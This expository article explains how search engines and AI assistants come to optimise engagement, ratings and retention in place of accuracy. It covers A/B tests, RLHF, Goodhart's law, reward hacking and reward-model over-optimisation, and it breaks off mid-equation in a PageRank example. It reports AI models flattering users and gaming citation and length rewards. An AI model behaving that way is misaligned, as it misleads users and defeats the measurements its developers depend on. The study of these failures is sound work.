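# How Information Platforms Drift from Accuracy to Retention and Satisfaction

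## What platforms aim at and what they measure

An information platform is a service that people use to find things out, such as a search engine (Google or Bing), a social feed, or an AI assistant (ChatGPT). People come to it for information that is true and that they can check. The companies behind these services use measurements to improve them, but the measurements they can get quickly are mostly of other things, such as whether people clicked, liked an answer, or came back a week later. Over many rounds of improvement, these measures can replace accuracy as the goal developers actually work towards. This change is called drift when it builds up from many small choices without anyone deciding on it.

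Suppose a team that runs an AI assistant can release one of two candidate versions, A or B (the figures here are invented). Experts check 500 answers from each version and find 91% of A's correct and 89% of B's. The team also gives each version to 200,000 users for two weeks. Users of B press the thumbs-up button more often, and 41% of them come back in the second week, against 40% for A. The team releases B, and the decision is easy to defend even if everyone on the team cares about accuracy. With only 500 answers per version, the two-point gap in accuracy is about one standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, so A's lead might be luck. The one-point gap in returning users is more than six standard errors because the groups were so much larger, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

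### Goal, proxy and target

The *goal* is what the platform exists to achieve, here accurate and checkable information. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure, such as thumbs-up ratings or return visits. The *target* is the quantity the team actually uses to select changes, whatever its stated goal. In the story, the target was ratings and return visits. The team also measured accuracy but didn't use it to select changes. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the team selects or trains for a high score on the target. Picking the better of two versions applies a little pressure, while training a model on the score for weeks applies a lot.

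Companies sometimes publish a goal and a proxy side by side. The goal in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) is for users to leave having done what they came for, which the company says it cares about more than time spent or clicks. The proxy is whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which OpenAI says it watches because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

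*Accuracy* is the degree to which the information a platform gives its users is true. *Citation support* is whether a cited source backs the claim next to it. *Satisfaction* is users' judgement of an answer, which companies collect through ratings, surveys or choices between two answers. *Engagement* is how much people use the platform, measured by clicks, queries, messages or time spent. *Retention* is the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month.

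It is easy to run engagement and retention together. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, pull them apart for Microsoft's search engine Bing by writing the monthly number of queries as a product:

$$\text{queries per month} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The aim is for sessions per user to rise, on the view that satisfied users come more often. Queries per session should fall, provided that people complete their task, since someone who has to search four times for one thing has had poor service. But queries per session can also fall because people give up. The total number of queries, a measure of engagement, can therefore rise because satisfied users come more often or because poor results make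 people search more.

These quantities can differ widely. For example, someone with influenza might ask an assistant whether antibiotics will help. The correct answer is no, because antibiotics act on bacteria and influenza is a virus. If the assistant says this but links to a page about the dates of the flu season, its answer is true but unsupported. If it replies that influenza is a contagious respiratory illness and links to a health authority's page that confirms this, its answer is true and supported but doesn't help the user, although it will probably draw a second question, which counts as engagement. If it warmly replies that a short course of antibiotics should make the user well within days, its answer is false but may please someone who was hoping for a prescription. Since most people recover from influenza anyway, that user may get better, credit the advice, leave a thumbs-up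 and return with another question.

### How companies change their platforms

Search engines and feeds score each candidate item for the query or the user and show the items in order of score, so changing the platform largely means changing the scoring. Engineers can guide this work with relevance labels, which are judgements of how well a page fits a query. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) argues that these labels reflect only one aspect of a search engine's quality, and that there is therefore a strong need to consider what users do, especially what they click. Kohavi and colleagues give the example of the query "Mahjong", where the first result could be an authoritative site like Wikipedia or a site where one can play the game. User behaviour can partly settle which should come first, but reading the two pages cannot. Engineers at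 the Chinese search engine Baidu built a model that infers from behaviour whether a whole search session satisfied the user. *Behavior-based evaluation of session satisfaction* (2018) reports that the model did this better than human annotators.

Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a change is an improvement. The platform randomly assigns users to the existing version or the changed one, keeps each user in the same group on every visit, logs what they do and compares the groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the change. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on such tests, describes how a Microsoft employee suggested longer headlines for the ads on Bing in 2012. The idea sat in a backlog for more than six months until a developer tested it on real users. Revenue rose by 12%, which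 nobody had predicted and which was worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, with no significant harm to the main measures of user experience. Bing now runs more than 10,000 tests a year. Only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, which is a fair reason to trust tests over opinions.

Each test needs a metric for judging which version wins, known in the industry as the *overall evaluation criterion*. Kohavi and colleagues describe it as the metric that drives the go/no-go decision, which makes it a target in the sense above. Kohavi, Tang and Xu say that it must be measurable within the test, typically one to two weeks, and that the company must believe it causally drives the company's long-term aims. For a search engine, they suggest some combination of sessions per user, successful sessions, time to success and advertising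 revenue, none of which measures whether the pages users reached were accurate.

AI assistants change through A/B tests too, but also through training on human ratings. The method's full name is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early model of this type. They hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

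1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several outputs for the same request from best to worst. A second model, the *reward model*, learned from these rankings (for about 33,000 requests) to predict which output the contractors would prefer.
3. The assistant wrote answers to about 31,000 further requests, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm adjusted the assistant so that high-scoring answers became more likely. This step used no new human labels.

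The team could then collect new rankings on the improved assistant and repeat the last two steps. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that comparisons work better than scores out of ten because people's absolute scores are inconsistent. With the reward model, the company doesn't have to ask a person about every answer.

A reward model takes in a text and puts out a single number $r$. In the usual formulation, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

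$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made. Another laboratory, Anthropic, interpreted the score the same way in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The formula has no separate term for truth, which affects the score only as far as raters noticed it and preferred it.

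On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. More recent training also uses more than a single rating. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. It describes reward signals that assess whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for the model, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. If a candidate model passes internal checks, OpenAI runs a small A/B test and looks at thumbs up and down, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use.

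### Why accuracy is slow to measure

Someone who knows the subject has to read and check each answer. To detect the gap between the two versions at 91% and 89% four times out of five, at the usual 95% confidence level, the team would need about 3,500 checked answers from each version. At 15 minutes per answer, a single comparison would take about 1,750 hours, or one expert's working year. A company that ran 10,000 such tests a year would need roughly 10,000 experts. Putting the same questions to both versions would reduce the work, but it would still take far more than logging clicks.

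Developers have responded to this cost by asking people an easier question: which of two answers is better. They did this for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions from web pages, even though accuracy was central to its task. The survey *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) explains that producing a correct reference answer for such tasks takes a lot of labour. *SuperHF* (2023) similarly notes that, for training data in general, comparisons often cost less at scale than good written examples.

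Money does not remove the other difficulties. On some questions experts disagree, or the evidence changes after the answer is given, and then a checker can at most judge whether the answer represents the dispute fairly. People also discover errors late or not at all. They usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they are badly placed to notice a wrong one, and the influenza patient who recovered on schedule will not report an error.

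Clicks arrive within seconds. Ratings arrive almost as fast, but only from users who leave them. Return visits take about a week and cover everyone in the test. Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend data that a company can collect cheaply and broadly, and advise teams to agree on surrogates when a goal is too hard to measure. Kohavi and colleagues use a surrogate at Bing. They would rather count completed tasks per user, but they have no good way to identify tasks, so they count sessions.

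Accuracy is sometimes easy to measure, as with mathematics problems that have known solutions, and a company can rerun a fixed set of such problems on every new version. But these tests cover only questions that have already been settled, and a company can measure accuracy without using the results to decide what to release. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had used its tests for hallucination (confident invention of facts) more to track progress than to block launches. In the same post, it committed to letting such problems block future launches.

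### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The worry that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it is older than the web. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, and by 1975 the relationship had broken down worst for the measures they had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law*, an account reposted in 2018, he recalls that he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line". The familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was sharpening a line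 from *The 'awful idea of accountability'* by Hoskin (1996). The psychologist Donald Campbell had independently reached a similar law in a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011). He argued that the more people use an indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. When test scores become the goal of teaching, he wrote, they stop being a good guide to what pupils know, and the teaching gets worse.

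### The thesis in five premises

Applied to information platforms, the argument runs as follows.

1. Accuracy is costly to measure, and the proxies for it are cheap.
2. At first the proxies correlate with accuracy.
3. Companies select changes to their platforms on the proxies.
4. Under selection the correlation weakens, and it may reverse.
5. No step needs an intention to mislead.

The claims about cost, the initial correlation and how companies select changes are factual. Each may hold for one platform and fail for another, so they have to be checked against each platform's budgets, data and release decisions. The claim that selection weakens the correlation follows mathematically from stated assumptions about how proxy and goal vary together, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which this can come about. Whether a real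 platform meets those assumptions and selects hard enough for the effect to matter is also a factual question. For reward models, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) describes a reported pattern in which the true reward first increases and then decreases as optimisation continues.

The premise about intention is an observation about the argument, not a measurement or a theorem. None of the other four premises is about anyone's motives, so the conclusion does not depend on motives. A particular company may still intend to mislead, but showing that would require separate evidence.

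## Why a proxy diverges from its goal when it is optimised

Selecting for a proxy can weaken its link to accuracy in several ways, which need different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant sort them into four variants of Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. More than one can affect the same platform at once. Some only make a gain look larger than it is, while others can leave users with less accurate information than they had before optimisation began.

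### The four variants

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose a search company tries out many ranking formulas and has experts check each one's results on 500 queries. The highest-scoring formula is probably good, but it probably also got lucky with the queries. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. If true quality and noise vary equally widely, half of the winner's lead is luck on average. The company still gets an improvement, but a smaller one than it expected. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure avoids this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, says this variant seems the easiest to beat, because the expected shortfall can be calculated in advance with Bayes' rule.

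*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a platform outside the range in which people observed the proxy and the goal together. Among answers of 50 to 300 words, raters may prefer the longer ones because they are more complete. A reward model trained on those choices scores long answers highly, so the assistant learns to write 1,500 words, most of them padding. Here the learned relationship was only ever an approximation. In other cases the relationship is correct within the observed range but changes beyond some boundary. For example, two minutes on a page may mean that someone is reading it, but after two hours it is more likely that they left the tab open.

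*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a company changes the proxy directly and breaks its connection to the goal. Suppose careful publishers check their facts and also print biographies of their authors, so that pages with biographies tend to be more accurate. A search engine can make its results somewhat more accurate by ranking these pages higher. But if the company gives every publisher a tool that adds biographies automatically, more pages will have biographies without being more accurate, because the tool doesn't make publishers more careful.

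*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people pursuing their own goals, such as spammers who create links because a search engine uses them to rank pages. Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in this category. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this kind of pressure on search that uses language models. One model ranked documents for each query, and a simple classifier found the five features that best separated the top tenth from the rest. A second model then rewrote some of the lower-ranked documents to match the top tenth on those features, with instructions to preserve the facts. A third model judged quality. At the start, documents that matched the top tenth more closely also tended to be better. After 20 rounds, this correlation had fallen in all six subject areas, by 0.068 on average, but was still positive in each. Average quality barely changed in several areas and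 rose in one. When the rewriting targeted random features instead, the correlation fell much less or not at all in the three areas tested. The simulation is therefore evidence that this pressure weakens the link between ranking and quality, but not that it reverses it. The simulation also kept the ranking model fixed, whereas a search company could respond.

The online commentary *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because Goodhart was describing statistical relationships that collapsed, while noise alone only makes the option with the highest proxy score turn out worse than its score suggested.

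### Picking the best of 100

A small model shows when selection goes from disappointing to harmful. Let $A$ be the accuracy of a candidate version of an assistant and $P$ its pleasingness, meaning how much users like its answers. Both follow a standard normal distribution across the candidates, so zero is the average candidate and one is one standard deviation above it. They are jointly normal with correlation $r$. The team measures both without error and releases whichever of 100 candidates has the highest score

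$$S = A + kP,$$

where $k$ is the weight on pleasingness. The expected accuracy of the winner follows in three steps.

1. The variance of $S$ is $1 + k^2 + 2kr$.
2. The largest of 100 independent normal draws lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore $2.51\sqrt{1+k^2+2kr}$.
3. Each additional unit of $S$ comes with an average of $(1+kr)/(1+k^2+2kr)$ units of $A$, which is the covariance of $A$ and $S$ divided by the variance of $S$.

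Multiplying the last two results gives

$$E[A_{\text{winner}}] = 2.51\,\frac{1+kr}{\sqrt{1+k^2+2kr}}.$$

If the team selects on accuracy alone ($k=0$), the winner's expected accuracy is 2.51. If pleasingness has equal weight and is unrelated to accuracy ($k=1$, $r=0$), this drops to 1.77, which loses about 30% of the possible gain but is still far better than the average candidate. With $k=2$ and $r=-0.7$, expected accuracy is $-0.68$. A version with that accuracy is less accurate than three quarters of the candidates, even though accuracy still counts fully towards the score.

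The table keeps $k$ at 2 and changes only the correlation.

| Correlation $r$ | Winner's expected accuracy | Winner's expected pleasingness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 2.37 |
| 0 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2.17 |
| −0.7 | −0.68 | 2.20 |

A team that looked only at pleasingness would see nearly the same success in every row.

Selection raises accuracy when $1+kr$ is positive and lowers it when $1+kr$ is negative. At $r=-0.7$, it lowers accuracy once pleasingness has more than about 1.43 times the weight of accuracy. At equal weights it never does. Having more candidates makes either effect larger. With 10,000 instead of 100, the factor 2.51 becomes 3.85, and the $-0.68$ becomes $-1.04$. As long as $k$ and $r$ stay fixed, harder selection therefore either keeps helping accuracy or keeps hurting it. Accuracy can rise and then fall only if something else changes as selection gets harder.

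The correlation $r$ is likely to change as the team makes improvements. Early on, many possible changes improve both accuracy and pleasingness, such as repairing a search tool that returns outdated pages. These changes score best, so the team adopts them first, and each can be made only once. Many of the remaining changes trade one quality for the other. Removing a caveat makes an answer more pleasing but less accurate, and correcting a user's mistaken assumption does the reverse. Nobody keeps proposing changes that make both worse, so $r$ is likely to be negative among the remaining candidates, though a new technique or a better underlying model can make more joint improvements possible.

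Selection can also create a negative correlation between accuracy and pleasingness by itself. Suppose the two are independent and the team shortlists the top 1% of candidates by $A+P$. Within the shortlist, their correlation is about $-0.82$. The shortlisted candidates have nearly the same total, so one with more pleasingness usually has less accuracy. If user ratings then decide among them, the winner will tend to be one of the less accurate on the shortlist, though probably still more accurate than the average candidate in the original pool.

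### When the proxy leaves something out

The score in this example at least included accuracy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit part of what people want. Its model describes the world by $L$ attributes. Utility $U$ rises with every attribute, but so does a cost function $C$, and only states $s$ with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. Once resources are used up, at $C(s) = 0$, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the system a fixed proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and rises with each of them. Utility, cost and the proxy are all continuous functions. The system raises the proxy step by step, and the proxy converges to its highest achievable value.

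The theorem also requires that, for every utility level $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that endless gains in one attribute cannot make up for endless losses in another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under these assumptions and for any $u$, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to $u$ or lower if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. They also prove that if the closed-and-bounded condition fails, this loss is not guaranteed for at least one incomplete proxy.

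In outline, the proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy value among all possible states with utility of at least $u$. Slightly reducing an attribute that the proxy omits leaves the proxy value unchanged but frees resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than every state with utility of at least $u$, so its utility must be below $u$. A system that keeps improving the proxy will therefore eventually bring utility below $u$.

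Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality only. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each (the starting figures are invented), for a utility of 16. As resources shift towards revenue and engagement quality, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5. The proxy can still rise after that, but when revenue and engagement quality reach 7 each, the other two have fallen to 1 each and utility is back to 16. If none of the four can go below zero, the process ends with revenue and engagement quality at 7.07 each and diversity and well-being at zero. Utility is then 14.1, below where it started, while the proxy has risen from 2 to 14.1.

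On an information platform, accuracy could be the attribute the proxy omits, competing with the others for staff time, computing power and space in the answer. The theorem still applies if the platform adds more measures to the proxy, as long as one attribute is missing. The theorem's assumptions are demanding, though. Accuracy measured as a percentage can't fall below zero, so the loss has a limit. A platform that isn't yet using its resources well can improve every attribute at once, and a company may stop optimising or change the proxy long before optimisation is complete.

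A proxy can also fail by rewarding a step towards the goal as if it were valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach a very valuable goal. The agent loses one unit of true reward for each step it spends in the intermediate state, and after reaching the goal it goes a long time without reward before it can try again. If the proxy gives the intermediate state even a twentieth of the goal's value, the policy that scores best on the proxy is to stay there forever, losing one unit at every step. A platform takes a similar risk if it treats return visits as valuable in themselves.

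### When two reward functions cannot come apart

It would be convenient to have a proxy that never conflicts with the goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. *Reward hacking* is their name for optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are its expected total rewards under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two available policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

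$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two reward functions are *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward and lower the other, and *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, it never reverses the owner's preference between two cleaning plans, although it may score them equally when the owner prefers one. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe, but only if the details it omits never matter more in combination than those it includes.

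This kind of safety disappears when the system can choose at random between actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often each action occurs, so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. If poor, decent and excellent answers are worth 0, 8 and 10 to users, and a proxy scores them 0, 2 and 10, both put the answers in the same order. But an assistant that always gives decent answers is worth 8 and scores 2, while one that gives poor and excellent answers equally often is worth only 5 but scores 5. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem, but limiting the choice to a finite list of policies does guarantee that at least one non-trivial unhackable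 pair of reward functions exists.

This result establishes that a harmful switch exists, not that training will find it, so it is less alarming for a company choosing a metric than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and they call for work on proxies that are approximately safe, or safe under limited optimisation. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar view by a different route. It proves that any error in a proxy, however small, leaves room for a catastrophic error, but notes that the proxy in its proof is not a natural one and that most natural proxies should do well if they have to satisfy a strong enough condition.

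### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested whether reversal happens in practice. Most later work starts from their experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimised assistants against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

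They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the assistant writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. In reinforcement learning, training changes the assistant itself. In both cases, they measured how far the result had moved from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

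where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after optimisation. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 100 gives about 3.6 units, or nats. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold scores fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

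The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. With both methods, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Setting the derivative to zero puts the gold score's peak for best-of-$n$ at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, half the distance at which the gold score returns to its starting value under the formula. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, about 37% of the corresponding distance.

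Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it also predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores held up better as optimisation increased. Proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger assistant gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce such a peak, because the gold score would then rise whenever the proxy score did. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall after the peak mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the answers away from those the reward model was trained on.

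The main limitation is that the experiment compares a small model only with the gold model, a larger one trained to predict human choices. Those choices differ from what people want, and both may differ from the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that raters sometimes choose options that only appear to match their intentions. A falling gold score is therefore strong evidence that over-optimisation happens, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

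Some newer methods train an assistant directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They treat the quality of answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, much as in the best-of-100 example. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the allowed KL divergence and $p$ the share of answers relevant to a given request, the achievable gain has a ceiling of roughly

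$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}}.$$

Moving further from the starting model helps only while the data are sufficient to distinguish good answers from bad ones. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and nobody can reliably pick the best of the answers they leave out. By this reasoning, the allowed divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The divergence of best-of-$n$ is roughly $\log n - 1$, so the number of candidates, $n$, should grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

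Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold score. This means the score improves slowly with more data, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The exact form of the curve is less certain, because a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well and, for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, slightly better. The gold standard was again a model, and they leave tests with human preferences and full training for future work.

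### When optimising a proxy is harmless

Optimising a proxy is not always harmful. In the best-of-100 example, more selection keeps improving accuracy whenever $1+kr$ is positive. Gao and colleagues' curves rise before they fall, so moderate optimisation helped in their experiment. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which researchers deliberately built faulty proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

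The size of the rare, extreme errors matters a great deal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is error. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as $x$ grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Normal errors are light-tailed. A score capped at five stars is also light-tailed, but a count of how often people shared an article may be heavy-tailed because it can run from zero to millions.

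If a team accepts only answers whose proxy score $U$ exceeds a threshold and keeps raising that threshold, the result depends on the distributions of the error $X$ and the true utility $V$. When $X$ and $V$ are independent, $V$ has no upper limit and the tail of $X$ falls off fast enough, as a normal tail does, the average utility of accepted answers grows without limit, even though the proxy overstates their quality. If $X$ is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of $V$, average utility eventually returns to the level of an ordinary answer, because extremely high scores then almost always result from a very large error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar difference. Normal errors produce only a weak effect, but if the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal, proxy and goal are negatively correlated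 among the highest-scoring options.

Kwa and colleagues also checked two open reward models. One gave scores that looked approximately normal on random text. The other gave ambiguous results on random text, but its scores looked light-tailed on answers from a real assistant, which is the more relevant test. These results are encouraging for those two models but may not hold for other sources of reward. The favourable theorem also requires error and utility to be independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. If part of the error comes from rewarding flattery, and flattery displaces corrections, then answers with high error will tend to be less accurate.

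Updating the proxy can also help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who revises the proxy at regular intervals can, in theory, keep gaining utility. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a reward model trained on fresh labels in each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up, and it leaves regressional Goodhart unchanged. New labels from the same raters would also repeat any consistent mistakes.

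### Stopping early and staying close

If true performance rises and then falls, the best place to stop optimising is the peak. A team can watch the proxy continuously, but finding the peak requires measuring the goal, which is the expensive measurement the proxy was supposed to replace. Occasional expert checks would locate the peak roughly. A team can also stop early as a precaution, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule for doing so in small simulated environments. The rule prevented true reward from falling in every case, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

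Developers more often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

$$E[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where a larger $\beta$ (unrelated to the one in the curves) keeps the assistant closer to its original behaviour. The hope is that the proxy remains reliable for answers like those on which it learned. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty behaved like early stopping: the gold score at a given distance was no better with the penalty than without it, and training simply came to rest sooner. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

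Staying close to the starting model at least limits how far light-tailed error can inflate the average reward, but it sets no such limit when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$. One answer in a million then has an error above 1,000. An assistant that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average proxy reward by at least one point, while diverging from the starting model by only 0.006 nats. More extreme errors require even less divergence. With errors above a million, the assistant can gain at least one point for about 0.00001 nats. If the error followed a standard normal distribution, raising its average by one point would require at least half a nat. Kwa and colleagues prove the general result without assuming independence. They show that under heavy-tailed error, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost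 no divergence from the starting model and no more true utility than that model. Training might not find these policies, and a bounded reward rules them out. When they searched for text that scored extremely high on the second of their two reward models, they found none that gave a large gain for little divergence. Using the best such text in 1% of answers would have required over 13 nats of divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03.

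Combining a bounded reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model still doesn't guarantee good answers. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and longer answers, capped each contribution and added a small KL penalty. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%. This doesn't clearly show that the model became worse at law, because the share of questions to which it gave a properly formatted answer also fell, from 90% to 11%. Its responses had grown to the maximum length, so the final line with the answer was often cut off. It was right on 66% of the roughly 35 questions it did answer, but these were too few to show whether its ability had changed. They didn't test a longer limit, so they can't tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing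 to an answer. A stronger penalty would have kept the model closer to its original behaviour, but it would also have held back any useful change.

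## Citation as a stand-in for accuracy

Sahoo and Shenk rewarded their legal model for citing because good legal answers usually cite something. Search engines and AI assistants rely on citations for a similar reason, since careful writers tend to cite more than careless ones. Readers can also follow a citation to its source, and a company can count citations without knowing whether any claim is true. Citation is therefore a fairly good proxy for accuracy as long as nobody selects hard for it. A platform that used to select on citations and now selects on satisfaction has replaced one proxy with another. Whether its users are worse off depends on which proxy stays closer to accuracy when the platform optimises for it.

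A platform can add more citations, choose citations that better support its claims, or cite more accurate sources, and doing one doesn't guarantee the others. Suppose a parent asks whether an eight-month-old baby may have honey. Doctors advise against it before the first birthday because honey can carry spores that cause infant botulism. One assistant says no, names the disease and links to four honey recipes. Its answer is true, but none of the links supports it. Another assistant says that a spoonful will soothe a cough and links to a parenting blog that recommends it. The blog fully supports the answer, but the answer is false and dangerous. A program can count the links, and anyone who reads the linked pages can check whether they support the answers, but judging the blog's advice takes medical knowledge.

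### Links as citations

Google's founders applied the idea of citation to the whole web by treating a link from one page to another much like a reference in a scholarly article. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, presented a prototype that covered at least 24 million pages and made heavy use of links. Its ranking method, PageRank, gives a page a high score if other pages with high scores link to it:

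$$PR(p) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{q \to p}\frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pages, the sum runs over all pages $q$ that link to $p$, and $L(q)$ is the number of links on page $q$. The constant $d$ is usually 0.85. A page's PageRank is the share of time someone would spend on it if they surfed the web at random, following a link on the current page 85% of the time and jumping to any page otherwise.

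Take a web of three pages, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The scores have to satisfy three equations:

$$PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85\,PR(C)$$
$$PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85\,\frac{PR(A)}{2}$$
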